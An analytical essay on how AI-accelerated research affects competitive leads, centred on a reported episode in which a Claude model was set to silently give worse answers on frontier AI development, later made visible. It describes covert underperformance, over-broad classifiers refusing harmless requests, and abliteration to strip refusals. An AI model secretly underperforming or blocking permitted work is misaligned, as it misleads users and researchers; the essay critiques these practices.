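A lead of 30 months of progress is also different from a lead of 30 months on the calendar. At 3.16 times the old pace, the leader covers 30 months of progress in about nine and a half months, so the dates on which the two developers reached the same level would be only that far apart. Measured lags of open models behind the frontier are calendar gaps too, so when the frontier is speeding up, the lag can stay steady while the difference in capability grows.

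### What sharing does to frontier pace

As in the simpler case of developers A and B, sharing increases the spread of acceleration but doesn't change the leader's pace in any row of the table. The pace of the frontier changes only if sharing changes what the leader does, what the leader knows, or who the leader is.

The leader may react to the competition by buying more chips, since its lead would stay at 4 months instead of growing to 30. Doubling its experiment compute would raise its pace from 3.16 to 4.47 if σ is 1, and from 1.82 to 3.33 if σ is 0.5. In the second case, the extra chips add more to its pace than the AI model did. A leader with a long lead may also feel able to slow down and test its systems more carefully, which is harder with a competitor close behind.

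Ideas may flow back from the follower to the leader through publications or staff who change jobs. Suppose a tenth of the follower's progress is new to the leader and reaches it this way. With σ at 1, the leader's pace is 3.26 if the follower has no access and 3.48 if it has full access. The difference is modest with one follower but would grow with many followers working on different ideas.

The follower may also overtake the leader. Suppose it has twice the leader's experiment compute and σ is 1. Without the AI model its pace is 1.41, so it falls further behind every month. With full access its pace is 4.47, so it catches up in about three months, and the frontier then advances at that pace. Sharing is therefore most likely to speed up the frontier when the recipient is behind on models but ahead on chips.

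Hosted access can instead slow the leader. If serving the follower takes a fifth of the leader's experiment compute, the leader's pace falls from 3.16 to 2.83 with σ at 1, or from 1.82 to 1.48 with σ at 0.5. The follower's payments may cover replacement chips. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a 2026 paper by Cunningham, Althoff and seven other economists, notes that outside investment pays for most of what AI companies spend. A leader whose research impresses investors could therefore buy chips without selling access to the model.

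### Whether the faster pace would last a year

The example assumes each developer's pace stays constant for twelve months. In practice, diminishing returns would slow them down, and better AI models would speed them up.

Cunningham and colleagues provide figures for testing this assumption. They put growth in both staff and chips at frontier developers at about threefold a year, and assume that research effort overall grows at the same rate. Algorithmic efficiency has also roughly tripled each year over the same period, so each year developers need a third as much training compute to reach a given level of capability. The old pace of 1 therefore already depended on rapidly growing inputs.

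A one-time jump of 3.16 times in research effort gives the leader the level of effort it would otherwise have reached about 12.6 months later. In the standard model of innovation, the benefit of such a jump levels off at 12.6 months of extra progress. The lead would then approach about 17 months, instead of reaching 30 after a year and still growing. If the follower multiplied its labour by 4, the lead would approach 9 months. This correction doesn't change the order of the cases, but 30 months looks much too high unless the AI model keeps improving.

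The lead keeps growing if each AI model helps the leader build a better one quickly enough. Cunningham and colleagues measure the strength of this loop by multiplying three responses:

1. how much algorithmic efficiency rises when research effort rises;
2. how much research effort rises when AI models become more capable;
3. how much capability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises.

If the product is above 1, progress accelerates even without more people or chips, which the paper calls self-sustaining acceleration. The paper sets the first response at about 1. For the third, it uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which tripling efficiency adds about 7 points. With these values, acceleration is self-sustaining if each extra point raises research productivity by at least 15 percent.

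Their rough estimate of the actual productivity gain is 9 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, the evidence that AI sped up engineering was inconclusive. Anthropic staff later reported being four times as productive, which is about what a 9 percent gain per point compounds to over 16 points. At 15 percent per point, productivity would have risen roughly tenfold.

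Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also comes from a survey about Claude Mythos Preview, not the model whose score they use. The figure covers only what staff can do, and research also needs chips. In the worked example with σ at 1, a fourfold gain in labour only doubles the pace, which would lower the 9 percent per point to about 4 percent.

But an average since early 2025 can hide a recent rise. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues infer that the gain per point has been increasing, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan and colleagues similarly judge that the gains have not reached the threshold but are probably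 approaching it.

In a July research note for METR (2026), Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, who work there and co-wrote the paper, call the calibration "very loose" and identify the effect of capability on algorithmic progress as the most uncertain link. The example assumes a tenfold gain for this link, and the paper gives no basis for judging whether 10 is reasonable. METR's benchmark estimate for Anthropic, 1.9 times the earlier pace, would correspond to a labour gain of about 3.6 with σ at 1 and 19 with σ at 0.5. That calculation wrongly assumes that AI was the only cause of the faster pace and that experiment compute stayed the same.

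### Forethought's estimates of the returns to research

Once AI systems do all the research, the size of the gap depends heavily on *r*, the return on research effort. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, puts *r* at about 1 to 4 based on past evidence. The best data come from image recognition, where Epoch AI's central estimate is 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4). Estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a type of logic problem. Forethought then adjusts these figures upwards for improvements the studies miss.

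Computing power also grew over the period these studies cover, so Forethought lowers its range to about 0.5 to 2 for a developer with fixed hardware. The reduction is a judgement rather than a measurement, made partly because each new scale of hardware may have brought its own easy discoveries.

The two ends of this range lead to very different gaps. At 0.5, each doubling of software takes twice as long as the one before, so the leader's rapid progress soon slows. At 2, each doubling takes about 29 percent less time than the one before, and a leader with exclusive access would extend its lead faster than in the worked example.

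Exclusive access could matter a great deal even if the feedback loop weakens. Forethought considers a developer that doubles its software in the first month after full automation, with *r* at 0.7. Each later doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, but software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. A competitor without the AI model would miss most of that improvement, even though there was no runaway acceleration.

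Cunningham and colleagues describe another way acceleration could fade. AI may be much better at improving some parts of training than others, and some of those parts have limited room for improvement. For example, if the code that runs on the chips already reaches 50 percent of the possible efficiency, perfecting it can only double the speed. Progress then comes in a "growth spurt" that ends when AI cannot speed up the remaining work.

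This affects when a developer would have to share. If the leader's gain comes from a limited stock of easy improvements, a follower that gets the AI model a year later can make the same improvements and close the gap that opened in the meantime. If the gain continues, late access only stops the gap from growing. In the original example with σ at 1, giving the follower full access after twelve months would leave it about 30 months behind for as long as both developers progressed at the same pace.

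### The dispute over compute bottlenecks

Lowering σ from 1 to 0.5 halves the lead that exclusive access produces, and the evidence does not show which value is closer to the truth. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages over those years. If companies responded by using much more compute per employee, the two inputs are easy to substitute for each other. This approach gave an estimate of 2.58.

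Whitfill and Wu then assumed instead that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. As those models grow, each experiment uses more compute, and its price rises faster than wages. Under this assumption, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra labour would achieve nothing without more experiments.

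With equal weights, the two estimates give very different results in the worked example. At 2.58, the leader's pace is 4.6, and its lead after twelve months is about 47 months if it keeps the model to itself and 32 if the follower gets the fourfold gain. At zero, the leader's pace stays at 1 and the lead is 4 months in every case. In that case, giving the follower the AI model would not speed it up, and governments or companies worried about one developer pulling ahead should look at who has the chips.

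Neither estimate deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and had to estimate many of the wages and chip prices. They also assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. The two sources may define research compute differently, but the gap is large.

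The fixed ratio is a particular problem for the lower estimate, because it means that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong. The higher estimate is based on better data, but it changed more than it should have when they accounted for the size of training runs. This suggests that the simpler approach leaves out something important.

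Forethought expects AI researchers to find ways around a shortage of chips. More efficient algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. AI systems could also catch bugs before a run starts, stop failing runs early, and do more work on methods that need little computing power, such as improving the software around a model. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute, so small experiments can sometimes replace large ones.

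Whitfill and Wu's second approach contains a reply to part of this. Better algorithms make experiments more effective, but they also make frontier training runs more effective, and experiments have to keep up with those runs, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. The amount that each small experiment helps also stays the same, unless AI becomes better than people at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. If it did, and each experiment became twice as informative, that would have the same effect in the worked example as doubling *K*. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether experiments must grow with training runs, which Chan and colleagues consider unclear.

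If experiments must be run near frontier scale, even the leader could slow down. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the leader doubles the size of its training runs without adding any experiment compute. It can then run only half as many near-frontier experiments, and its pace is 0.95 times what it was originally, even with ten times the labour.

The equal weights are uncertain too. If a developer minimises its costs and σ is 1, labour's weight equals its share of research spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. With a weight of one third, the tenfold labour gain multiplies the leader's pace by only 2.15, and the leads are about 18, 11 and 4 months.

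Companies could reduce this uncertainty. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, or, more cheaply, asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Any company that did this would also learn how much it stands to lose by sharing its models.

### Whether AI multiplies all kinds of research labour

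The formula treats research labour as one quantity. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using models that anyone could buy access to. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike what it was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and separate funds for experiments. An author of each original paper then reviewed the result as if for the conference.

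The agents did all the engineering, including debugging rented chips and running hundreds of experiments, with human help on only one fault in the software that ran them. In a survey before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators expected the agents to get stuck on errors. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents started with ideas similar to the original authors'. They then tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up on the ambitious ones within hours, and wrote up the negative results. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of trying a different approach. GPT-5.6 Sol, run on one of the two questions with OpenAI's own agent software, failed in much the same way.

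Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They publish the reviews and much of the supporting material for others to check. The results describe the models of mid-2026 and may already be out of date, since OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra.

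The split between engineering and judgement makes a large difference to the example. Suppose that half of research labour is engineering, which AI makes ten times as fast, and half is judgement, which it does not speed up. If every project needs both, total labour rises by a factor of only 1.82. With σ between labour and compute back at 1, the leader's pace is then 1.35, and the leads are about 8, 5 and 4 months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* likewise treats research tasks as poor substitutes for one another. It also allows for parallel researchers duplicating each other's work, which would reduce the gain further.

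This split may be too pessimistic for frontier developers. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge they do not know how much frontier progress depends on open-ended questions. Much of that progress may come from raising a score that a computer can check, and agents are better at that kind of work than at open-ended questions.

The evidence on such tasks is mixed as well. The Decoder reports on a METR study of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The contest's 82 improvements had made training 33 times as fast. METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that people spent about 16 hours, worth roughly $2,500, on each further 1 percent of speed. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each, enough to pay people for about four such gains, and the models made only small contributions. They started from a highly optimised record, which left few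 easy improvements. In another experiment on the same contest, run by Prime Intellect and listed by Kirgis and colleagues, agents reportedly beat the human baseline.

These results also bear on the follower that "can afford only" a fourfold gain. Both Claude agents in the NeurIPS test finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so a larger budget would probably not have helped them. Model quality may matter more than budget. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) shows an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $150 in June, then climbed steeply from late July to the $600 that OpenAI reported. He guesses that the steep climb began when staff got the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, OpenAI's researchers spent more because they had a better model, and a follower without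 that model could not have caught up by raising its budget.

A second developer with experienced researchers but too few engineers would gain a lot from agents like those in the NeurIPS test, while one without good ideas would mostly produce weak papers faster. Kirgis and colleagues wanted to repeat the test with Claude Fable 5 but could not, because Anthropic had deliberately limited that model's help with frontier AI research.

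## Claude Fable 5: a model released with its help for AI developers limited

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 and limited its help with building frontier language models. Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to a small number of vetted partners, starting with organisations that defend critical software. The public version has extra safeguards, most of which are meant to stop people using the model for hacking or biological weapons. The safeguard on AI development is meant to stop them using it to build powerful AI systems of their own.

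### The hidden limits

The system card for the two models gave three examples of the work Anthropic had in mind. The first was pretraining pipelines, the software that gathers and prepares text for a model's main training run. The second was distributed training infrastructure, which spreads a training run over many chips. The third was the design of machine-learning accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run models.

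*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original passage, which Anthropic has since rewritten. Under that passage, Fable 5 would answer these requests less well than it could, without refusing them or passing them to another model, and Anthropic would not tell the user.

The card mentioned three methods for doing this. Prompt modification changes the text of a request before the model processes it. A steering vector is a set of numbers that the developer adds to the model's internal state as it runs, to make some kinds of output more or less likely. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains only a small number of parameters, so it takes little compute to make a variant of a model that performs worse on chosen topics. The card introduced these methods with "such as", so it is unclear which of them Anthropic used.

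Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. It also expected the limits to change little about the model except its usefulness for frontier development, according to wording quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

The limits could still have had a large effect on the organisations concerned. Suppose all the affected traffic came from 0.1 percent of organisations. If each sent an average amount of traffic, the limits would have affected about 30 percent of their traffic. If each sent ten times the average, the limits would have affected 3 percent. Anthropic did not publish the figures needed to tell which case is closer.

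Fable 5 also has a separate safeguard against distillation, which is easy to confuse with the one on frontier development because both protect Anthropic from competitors. The distillation safeguard targets people who collect the model's outputs on any subject to use as training data. The frontier development safeguard depends on the subject of the request, and applies even if the user never trains a model on the answers.

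The two safeguards also worked differently at launch. When the distillation safeguard triggered, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answered instead and Anthropic told the user. According to the launch announcement, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, more than 95 percent of sessions had no such switch. This figure covers the visible safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, but does not measure how often the hidden one acted.

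### The reversal

The passage was on page 13 of a 319-page document, but AI researchers found it within hours. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) reports that the critics included both open-source researchers, who often oppose Anthropic's policies, and AI safety experts, who usually support them. One critic was Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee who had co-led the company's work on an AI scientist.

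On 10 June, Anthropic apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". Willison (2026) reproduces the company's longer statement in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Anthropic kept the restriction but would no longer hide it from users. Requests that the safeguard flagged would now go to Opus 4.8, and the user would see this every time.

The revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 11 June, explains what happens when one of Fable 5's classifiers (separate AI systems that sort requests into categories) flags a request. In the web, desktop and mobile apps, the latest Opus model answers instead, and a notice identifies that model. Software that calls Fable 5 directly gets a refusal by default, with the reason given as a fixed category. The software's developer can choose to have an Opus model answer instead, and the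 response then records the switch.

US export controls led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 from 12 June until 1 July (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026), so there was little time in June to see how well the visible version worked.

The 0.03 percent estimate should not be applied to the visible version. The revised section of the card gives no percentage, and Anthropic warned when it made the change that users might see more false positives (harmless requests flagged by mistake). The original card said the limits would not affect the vast majority of coding work, while the revised one says the classifiers "should not impact the vast majority of AI development or research". The new claim is stronger in one respect, because AI research is a much smaller category than coding and much closer to what the limits target. But the wording is less certain, since "will not" has become "should not",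 and readers cannot check the claim without a percentage.

### Anthropic's reason

The system card refers readers to section 6.1 of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), where the company considers how it might add to global risk even if its own models are safe. By building powerful models, Anthropic may help other developers build them sooner, and those developers may have weaker safeguards.

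The February report describes several ways this could happen. Other developers could distil Claude, get hold of leaked intellectual property, or study Anthropic's models to work out how it improved them. Anthropic's commercial success could also draw more investment into AI, and its large orders for computing power could lead suppliers to build more.

The Fable 5 safeguard addresses a different case from these, in which a competitor simply asks Claude to help write its training code, so it extends the February argument to a new route. According to the original card, the reason for this was that recent models had become able to accelerate their own development.

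This is in tension with, but does not contradict, another judgement in the same card, that Mythos 5 did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's researchers and had not produced a sustained doubling of the company's pace. A model that speeds up research by 30 percent is far below the threshold for a dramatic acceleration but still useful to a competitor.

Anthropic was also unsure that faster AI development is bad. A footnote in the February report lists considerations on each side. Faster development leaves less time to study models that are capable enough to be informative but not yet very dangerous, and to practise safety measures on them. It also gives governments less time to adapt. But it might preserve the lead of democracies over authoritarian states. With faster development, very advanced AI might also arrive while developers still use something like today's training methods, which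 Anthropic thinks are less likely than some alternatives to give a model dangerous goals. It might also arrive while chips are still fairly scarce, which would limit any further acceleration.

The company says the effects of acceleration are hard to quantify and describes them as a caveat to its conclusion that risks are low. This account is candid, but it gives only modest support for restricting customers. The case for the safeguard depends more on whether it is bad for these particular developers to accelerate than on whether acceleration is bad in general.

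After the protests, Anthropic gave a further reason for the limits. In *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a spokesperson said that the United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and that the safeguards stop adversaries from using Claude to catch up, for example by optimising their own chips. This explains why accelerator design is on the list, but it is a weaker explanation for limiting American universities.

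### The ban in the contract

Anthropic's terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and the company told Fortune that such bans are standard in the industry. The classifier was meant to enforce this rule. A contract mostly restrains people who intend to keep it, and Anthropic wanted to avoid giving an advantage to those most willing to break it. Contracts can also be hard to enforce against companies in other countries, and breaches can be hard to discover.

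But the contract restricts what Claude's help is used for, while the classifier responds to the subject matter of a request. A competitor that asks Claude to fix an ordinary bug in the code for its next frontier model is probably breaking the terms, although nothing in the request would look unusual. A doctoral student who asks how to spread a training run over many chips may trigger the classifier without competing with anyone.

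Even the contract's ban is unclear in some cases. In its February report, Anthropic expected other frontier developers to be among the users of Claude Opus 4.6. Their staff could use it to write a sales page without breaking the ban, but it is much less clear whether they could use it to write internal software that also speeds up their research.

Some critics object to the contract itself. In *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, mkotlikov points out that Anthropic trained its models on the open internet and now treats people who want to learn from Claude's outputs as thieves. This complaint about fairness applies more directly to distillation than to help with training code. Still, it makes the contractual ban look less neutral, because Anthropic benefited from an openness that it does not extend to others.

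### The objection that hidden limits corrupt research

Researchers use a model's work as evidence, so they have more to lose than most users if the model secretly performs worse. Suppose a university team asks Fable 5 to implement two training methods and then compares them. If the safeguard weakens the code for only one method, the team may conclude that the better method is worse, and it would find no sign of the cause in its records.

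The limits would similarly have distorted benchmarks. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports the worry that academics would be unable to benchmark the model or do AI research in the public interest. Fable 5 would have scored too low on outside tests of AI research, which would have wrongly reassured people who use such tests to judge how close AI research is to automation.

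Nathan Lambert, who builds open models and writes Interconnects, argued that a model which becomes less intelligent without notifying him is "categorically misaligned". "Misaligned" usually describes a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend, whereas Anthropic intended this behaviour. But a user would have found it hard to tell the difference. One danger examined in Anthropic's February report is that a Claude model might sabotage research at other well-resourced AI developers. To an affected developer, such sabotage would have looked much like the hidden safeguard, because both would produce worse work with no explanation.

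Anthropic seems to have noticed the connection. The original system card's discussion of this sabotage risk included a footnote on the alignment of models that carried the hidden safeguard. According to the revised card's change log, Anthropic removed the footnote once the safeguard became visible.

In Anthropic's defence, it did disclose the practice. A company that wanted only to hold back its competitors could have said nothing. But someone running an experiment most needs to know which answers to distrust, and a general disclosure does not tell them.

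The visible fallback removes most of this problem, because an evaluator can now see which requests the safeguard blocked and leave them out of the score. The results will still have a gap, as they did for Kirgis and colleagues, but a missing result is much less harmful than a false one because the evaluator knows it is missing and can report that.

Lambert gave Anthropic credit for changing course quickly but thought this did not fully repair the damage to trust. Users learned about the hidden limits only because the system card mentioned them, and they have no easy way to confirm that a company has stopped using such methods.

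### The objection that the limits catch ordinary work

Neyshabur complained that Fable 5 would turn away people using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. If Anthropic's description is accurate, this is exaggerated, because training a model to read brain scans is not frontier language-model development and should not trigger the safeguard. Such a researcher might have had more trouble with the separate biology classifier. Understanding AI found that the classifier flagged the question "What is protein?" in its first days.

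Anthropic says it launched Fable 5 with classifiers that favoured robustness and coverage over precision so that it could release the model sooner. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before and was enthusiastic about the model, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

Classifiers can improve after launch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that by August an update had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent in the company's own tests. This suggests that most of the early biology fallbacks were unnecessary. The same may have been true of the safeguard on AI development, but the 85 percent applies only to biology, and AI development may be harder to classify.

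The other reply is that a false positive does the user little harm. The user still gets an answer from Opus 4.8, the model whose agents did all the engineering in the test by Kirgis and colleagues. Dianne Na Penn, an Anthropic product head, told Fortune that Fable 5 performed 10 to 20 points better than Opus 4.8 or other frontier models, without naming the benchmarks in the published remarks. So the user does lose something, but much less than with an outright refusal.

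The same reply weakens the case for the safeguard. If Opus 4.8 is good enough that an academic should not mind using it, a competitor will not mind very much either, because the restriction withholds only the difference in capability between the two models. This is the partial access case in the worked example of a leader and a follower.

The safeguard also affects some developers more than others. OpenAI and Google can use their own strong models for the work that Anthropic restricts. Small companies, universities and groups building open models depend more on what they can buy, so the safeguard probably hurts them most. But few of them could build a frontier system even with Fable 5's full help, because they lack the chips.

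### The objection that Anthropic exempts itself

Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group fast.ai, argued that Anthropic had chosen the opposite of the safe path. In his view, the company would keep using its best model to advance the frontier while hindering everyone else, which would increase the imbalance of power. He would prefer a rule that stops the leading lab from using its own top model for frontier research.

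This is right about the direct effects. The safeguard reduces the spread of faster AI development but does not slow development at the frontier, because Anthropic's researchers can still use Mythos 5 without the limits that apply to customers.

Anthropic's best reply, in its February report, is that staying at the frontier lets it develop safety practices, show that they are affordable, pass them on to other developers, and inform governments about what the most capable models do. On this view, a safety-minded company that slowed down would lose influence over other developers. Anthropic adds that it does not want to preserve its position at all costs.

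That argument depends on Anthropic being more careful than the developers it restricts. Several of the risks in its footnote, such as governments having less time to adapt, would follow from faster progress at any company, including Anthropic. The only reason it gives that applies specifically to other developers is that their safeguards may be weaker.

This may be true of many of them, but the classifier does not check, so a developer with excellent safety practices gets the same fallback as a careless one. Anthropic was setting up a way for vetted users to get the full capabilities for biology, but the system card's section on AI development describes no equivalent. If weak safeguards were the whole reason, Anthropic would probably give developers a way to show that theirs were strong.

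Anthropic's safeguards have had problems too. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. The change gives readers more reason to question Anthropic's confidence in the comparison, though it does not show that other developers are any safer.

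Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, thought the episode greatly strengthened the argument that companies use talk of AI safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Lambert likewise read the policy as an attempt to entrench Anthropic's lead. The revised card gives them a little support, since one of its section headings calls the original measures "competitive use safeguards".

thezvi takes a different view. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the restriction is legitimate even if the motive is partly commercial, because a company has good reason not to want others to build frontier models with its product. The serious mistake was hiding it. This is persuasive as a defence of Anthropic's right to set the terms on which it sells its model. It does not answer Howard, whose concern is what happens to everyone else when the company with the best model exercises that right.

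### Separating AI research help from other coding help

Requests that serve frontier AI development often look like ordinary technical requests, even for the specialised work that Anthropic singled out. Each of its three examples closely resembles work that the company has no reason to restrict.

| Target of the safeguard | Similar work with other purposes | What would help to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
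| Pretraining pipelines | Removing duplicate documents for a search engine; preparing text for a small research model | The amount of text and the size of the planned model |
| Distributed training infrastructure | Climate simulations on many processors; training a model on medical images | The number of chips and the kind of model |
| Accelerator design | University courses on chip design; low-power chips for cameras and phones | The intended workload and performance of the chip |

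A request may not include much of the information in the last column. A user asking why a training run keeps crashing may not say how many chips it uses. When Claude works as an agent inside a company's codebase, it has access to more context, including configuration files that list the size of the model being trained. A classifier with access to that context could make better decisions than one given only a single question.

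Even complete information about the project may not be enough, because a safety researcher studying how dangerous behaviour arises may need to train a model exactly as a frontier developer does.

Requests that serve frontier development are rare, so even a very accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the requests it flags. Suppose, hypothetically, that 3 requests in 10,000 serve frontier development. A classifier that catches all three and wrongly flags 1 in every 1,000 of the others would flag about 13 requests in 10,000, 10 of them by mistake.

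Anthropic's safeguard targets only the parts of AI development most specific to frontier models. This is sensible and probably spares most programmers, but it does not restrict the routine engineering that takes up much of a frontier developer's time. A classifier broad enough to cover that work would make Fable 5 nearly useless for programming.

A developer can separate only the most specialised AI research help from general coding ability. This is likely to get harder as models improve, because a model that can design and run experiments in any field can also do so in machine learning. General skill at reasoning and programming is also what companies are trying to sell.

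### Narrow hidden limits and robust visible ones

Anthropic explained in its apology why it had hidden the limits. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. An invisible one can be narrower, which allowed the company to ship quickly with very few false positives.

The reasoning is sound but incomplete. If users can tell when a safeguard has acted, each response shows them a little about where its boundary lies. A developer that expects determined users therefore has to set the boundary wider than the work it wants to restrict, which catches some harmless requests. If users cannot tell, the developer can set the boundary closer to that work.

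Before the change to a visible fallback, a small number of people would have received worse answers without knowing it. After the change, a larger number could expect to be switched to another model unnecessarily, but they would know about it and could rephrase a question that the classifier had wrongly flagged, use a different product, or complain.

Complaints are also useful to Anthropic, though it doesn't mention this in its explanation. Users can report a false positive only if they can see it. While the limits were hidden, the claim of "very few false positives" was based entirely on the company's own measurements, and a mistake in those measurements could have lasted for months. The filter that flagged a question about protein could be corrected quickly because people saw the error.

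According to an Anthropic help page, the company charges for some requests that it blocks before Claude has produced any output, including those blocked by the frontier-development, biology and distillation safeguards. Anthropic says the aim is to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. Making repeated attempts expensive is a reasonable way to protect a safeguard that users can see, but someone whose harmless question is blocked pays the same charge.

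For research help, visible limits seem clearly better. A false answer can spread through a whole project before anyone suspects it, whereas a visible refusal delays the user and perhaps costs a little money. Hidden limits might be justified for a capability that could kill many people within weeks, but Anthropic used visible fallbacks for biology and cybersecurity from the start. Because it had already accepted the disadvantages of visibility where the immediate danger was greater, its original choice to hide only the AI-development limits is difficult to defend on safety grounds.

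Willison wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. He thought the concern about self-improving AI sounded rather like science fiction when he first wrote about the limits in June. METR later found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which makes the concern look more reasonable but does not show that limiting Fable 5 slowed anyone down. Anthropic has published no evidence on whether it did, and such evidence would be hard to collect because nobody can observe how fast its competitors would have moved with unrestricted access.

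### Later models and other developers

Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, appears to have kept the limit. Anthropic's help page for both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 lists frontier language-model development among the areas where safeguards can block a request. The summary and introduction of the Fable 5.1 system card discuss safeguards only for biology and cybersecurity, but the help page is better evidence because it describes how the product works for customers.

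It is less clear whether Claude Opus 5 limits help with AI development. Its system card, quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 5*, describes cybersecurity safeguards similar to those of Fable 5, except that Opus 5 will look for vulnerabilities in source code, but that passage is only about hacking. The Fable 5 safeguard sends flagged requests to the latest Opus model, which suggests that Opus 5 does not have the limit, because rerouting requests would have little point if Opus 5 restricted the same work. It is also unclear whether Opus 5.5 has such a limit.

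Anthropic wrote in its revised card that flagged requests go to the most recent Opus model, which in June was Opus 4.8. If the company has kept to this, the fallback improves with each new Opus release. Opus 5 approaches Mythos 5 in some respects, according to its system card, so a developer that triggered the safeguard after Opus 5's release would have lost less than one that triggered it in June. Unless Anthropic also limits its newer Opus models, the safeguard mostly delays developers' access to stronger help.

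There is no public sign that OpenAI or Google has a similar limit. Their terms may prohibit customers from building competing models, which Anthropic says is standard, but such terms do not make a model less helpful. In June, Understanding AI judged that Fable 5's filters were almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model. Kirgis and colleagues were also able to run OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on an open-ended AI research question, though this was academic research, not frontier model development.

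This is weaker evidence than it would have been before June 2026. A company could secretly weaken its model's help with AI development, and users would struggle to distinguish that from a model that was bad at the task. Lambert responded by putting more hope in open models. He wrote that the episode had motivated his peers who build them, because they want AI they can trust, alter and control themselves.

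## Open-weight releases and distillation: access that cannot be withdrawn

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can keep using it unchanged. This protects users from the kind of hidden change Lambert objected to, but it also means the developer cannot take the model back. The leading open-weight models in 2026 came from Chinese companies and included Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro.

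### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer monitor how people use the model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an earlier Z.ai model by downloading it from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and running it on CAISI's own cloud servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) notes that none of the tests went through Z.ai's service. An AI company could run the model the same way to write training code, and Z.ai would have no record of it.

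Limits on use don't last either. The Fable 5 safeguard is a separate classifier on Anthropic's servers, so someone who had the weights could run the model without it. A developer can also train a model to refuse certain requests, but a technique called abliteration can undo this. Catherine Flick, a professor at the University of Staffordshire, explains in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that abliteration removes the refusals without adding new abilities. It would probably also remove refusals to help with AI research.

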